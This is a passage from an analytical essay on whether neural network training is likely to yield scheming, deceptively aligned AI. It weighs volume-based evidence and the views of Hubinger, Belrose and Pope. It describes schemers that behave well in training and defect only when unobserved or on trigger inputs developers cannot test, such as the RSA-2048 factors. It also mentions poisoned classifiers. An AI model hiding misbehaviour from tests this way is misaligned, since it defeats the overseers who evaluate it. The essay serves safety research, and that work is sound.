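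Some evidence in the volume literature might count against schemers. In a comment defending the essay, Belrose notes that the Gaussian process for untrained networks favours low-frequency functions, whose outputs change slowly as the inputs change. A schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it can safely do so. Random transformers are similarly biased towards functions that are insensitive to single-bit changes.

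This is a reasonable consideration, but useful language models have to respond sharply to small changes in their input. Adding "not" to a question can reverse the correct answer. If a network already has an internal signal for whether anyone is checking its work, a change in behaviour that depends on that signal may be simple for the network, even if it looks abrupt in the text. The tests on random networks cannot show whether such a change is simple, because those networks lack that signal.

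Scheming also takes extra computation. A schemer has to work out each time that good behaviour serves its long-term goal, whereas an AI with the intended goal can act on it directly. Hubinger accepts that a preference for fast algorithms would therefore make schemers less likely, but he thinks the preference is weak, because the smallest networks that can only just fit their training data tend to generalise badly.

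In a network of fixed size, however, the schemer's extra reasoning steps might require more units. That would leave fewer of the other weights free to vary, and so reduce the volume guaranteed by the theory of Guess and Check. Nobody knows whether a simpler goal would add more volume than the extra steps remove.

With so little evidence about premise 3, estimates differ widely. Hubinger gives about a 90% chance that reinforcement learning in complex environments would eventually produce deceptive alignment if developers kept scaling it up, and about 70% for language modelling, though he asks readers not to take the numbers too seriously. Belrose and Pope give perhaps a 0.1% chance or less that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems. The volume experiments do not rule out either estimate.

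### Goals that differ only in untested situations

The experiments compare networks only by their labels on the training set and a small test set. A schemer and an AI with the intended goal would count as the same function unless the test set included a situation in which the schemer stopped cooperating. An optimiser could therefore produce schemers far more often than sampling from the posterior would and still appear to match the posterior.

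Hubinger uses a simpler example that would make a good experiment. A network learns to separate two classes of objects that differ in both colour and shape, and is then tested on the same shapes with the colours swapped. He reports that networks always classify by colour, although a rule based on shape would fit the training data equally well. Both rules give the same string on objects with the original colours. If the test set included objects with swapped colours, the experimenters could check whether the colour rule is equally likely under SGD and the posterior.

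SGD ensembles and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo differed more on corrupted CIFAR-10 images than on ordinary ones, so agreement on familiar inputs may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

Even a carefully chosen test set might not expose a capable schemer. When Hubinger was asked why developers could not test an AI on inputs unlike its training data, he replied that it could restrict its bad behaviour to inputs that developers are unable to produce. He cites Paul Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number chosen to make finding its factors impractical. An AI could behave well until it sees the factors, which it could check with a single multiplication. Developers who do not know the factors cannot include them in a test.

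The problem is sometimes easier, as in CoinRun. According to a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, when researchers randomised the coin's position in just a couple of per cent of training episodes, the network learned to seek the coin. Going right no longer fitted all the episodes, and the network did not learn some stranger rule that did. This is encouraging for simple networks whose mistakes show up in training, but less reassuring about schemers, since a schemer that understood the task would also collect the coin wherever it was.

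### Small errors and close odds

Even if the experiments had used the right inputs, their precision might not be good enough. Let A and B be two goals, and let r be the factor by which the optimiser favours B over A, relative to the posterior. Then

$$\frac{P_{\text{SGD}}(A)}{P_{\text{SGD}}(B)} = \frac{1}{r} \times \frac{P_B(A)}{P_B(B)}$$

If prior volume favours A over B by 3 to 1 and the optimiser favours B fivefold, the odds become 3 to 5. If these are the only two possibilities, the probability of A falls from 75% to 37.5%. A fivefold deviation would count as agreement in the published plots, where functions typically lay within a factor of ten of the diagonal.

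Precision matters less if the difference in volume is huge. Hubinger measures the gap in bits, each of which doubles the odds. He says he would be surprised if deceptive and non-deceptive models were within one or two bits of each other, which is a twofold or fourfold difference. With a gap of 10 bits, the odds are about 1,000 to 1. Even if the optimiser made the favoured goal ten times less likely and the other ten times more likely, the favoured goal would still be about ten times as likely as the other. With a gap of 10,000 bits, errors of this size would make no difference.

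The reassurance assumes that the optimiser's bias stays within a factor of ten when the comparison covers more behaviour, which nobody has established. Suppose two functions give different labels to 100 inputs, and the optimiser shifts the odds between them by 2% for each of those labels, always in the same direction. The total shift is about sevenfold (1.02¹⁰⁰), which is small enough to count as agreement in the experiment. If the functions differed on 10,000 inputs, the same bias would shift the odds by a factor of about 10⁸⁶, or 286 bits. The difference in volume might grow too, but we can't tell from the agreement measured on 100 inputs which would grow faster.

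The argument also concerns the total probability of all functions that scheme, which can change more than a plot of individual functions suggests. In the MNIST experiment with noisy labels, the total probability of the functions that both methods found was only about four times lower under SGD than in the posterior sample. But the odds of getting one of these functions went from about 142 to 1 in favour in the posterior sample to about 3 to 1 against under SGD. If the posterior estimate was accurate, the odds shifted by a factor of about 440, or nearly 9 bits, which would almost cancel a 10-bit advantage.

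### Starting from a pretrained model

Premise 1 refers to volume under random starting weights, but the later stages of language-model training start from pretrained weights. Those stages might therefore easily reach a goal that is extremely rare among random networks, or be unable to reach a common one.

One way to choose a new prior comes from reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Belrose and Pope describe this as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the reward acts as evidence and the penalty keeps the model close to its prior. If the training reaches its optimum, the probability of response y to prompt x is

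$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀ is the pretrained model's probability for the response, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Two responses with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the pretrained model. If the pretrained model was 1,000 times as likely to give an honest answer as a deceptive one that earns the same reward, the trained model is too.

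This formula resembles the rule for the volume posterior, in which functions that fit the data keep their prior odds. But it gives the odds of two responses within one model, whereas the scheming argument depends on the odds that training produces one model rather than another. The formula also applies only to prompts whose responses training can adjust independently. In a situation that never arises in training, the model's behaviour depends on how weight changes made for other prompts carry over. Predicting that behaviour would require knowing the volumes of different functions near the pretrained weights, which the experiments with random starts did not measure.

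If pretraining strongly influences the final goal, the training text matters more than the initial weights. Belrose and Pope expect AIs to acquire goals by imitating patterns of behaviour in their training data, so the data would be the main evidence about what those goals are. Hubinger guesses that pretraining alone will not produce deception, because predicting text is such a simple objective that gradient descent may give the model that goal directly. He is less optimistic about later training towards a more complex objective, such as human approval.

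Pretraining affects premise 3 as well. A capable AI with the intended goal needs most of the same knowledge and planning ability as a schemer, and pretraining may already have supplied these abilities. The scheming argument should therefore compare schemers with equally capable non-schemers. One objection to the argument is that networks with random weights hardly ever have the abilities a schemer needs, but this doesn't affect the comparison because both kinds of AI are rare among random networks.

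### If proportional sampling held exactly

Suppose premise 1 were exactly true, with a test set wide enough to separate the goals and a prior suited to the starting point. The choice of optimiser and the order of the examples would then not affect how often each goal appeared. Proxies might still turn into long-term goals in some training runs, as Hubinger describes, but this would not make schemers more likely than their volume implied.

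More training data would not change the odds between two particular functions that both fit it, since those odds depend only on the functions' prior volumes. New examples could eliminate AIs that had learned the wrong proxy and schemers that made mistakes or revealed themselves, but could not change the odds between an AI with the intended goal and a schemer that answered every example correctly.

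Developers could still change the prior, for example by changing the architecture, or they could reject some networks after training. If non-schemers were 10 bits less likely than schemers, about one run in 1,000 would produce one, and developers could identify it if they had a reliable way to inspect a network's internal workings. With a gap of 10,000 bits, they would need around 10³⁰¹⁰ runs to get one. Hubinger similarly distinguishes a small gap, which modest interventions might close, from a large one, which would require a fundamentally different kind of training. He considers the size of the gap unclear, though he expects it to favour schemers.

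Exact proportional sampling would be equally compatible with a gap in the other direction. The question would then depend on the relative volumes of schemers and non-schemers, which nobody has measured. Scherlis and Belrose probably came closest when they found that a poisoned image classifier had a smaller local volume than an ordinary network. This is only weak evidence against premise 3, because the classifier had no goal and did not work out when to misbehave.

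A closer comparison would need two equally capable networks that behave alike in training, one of which abandons the intended behaviour in situations the experimenters can produce. The experimenters could estimate the local volume around each network's weights, but these estimates would leave out any other regions of weight space that produce the same behaviour.
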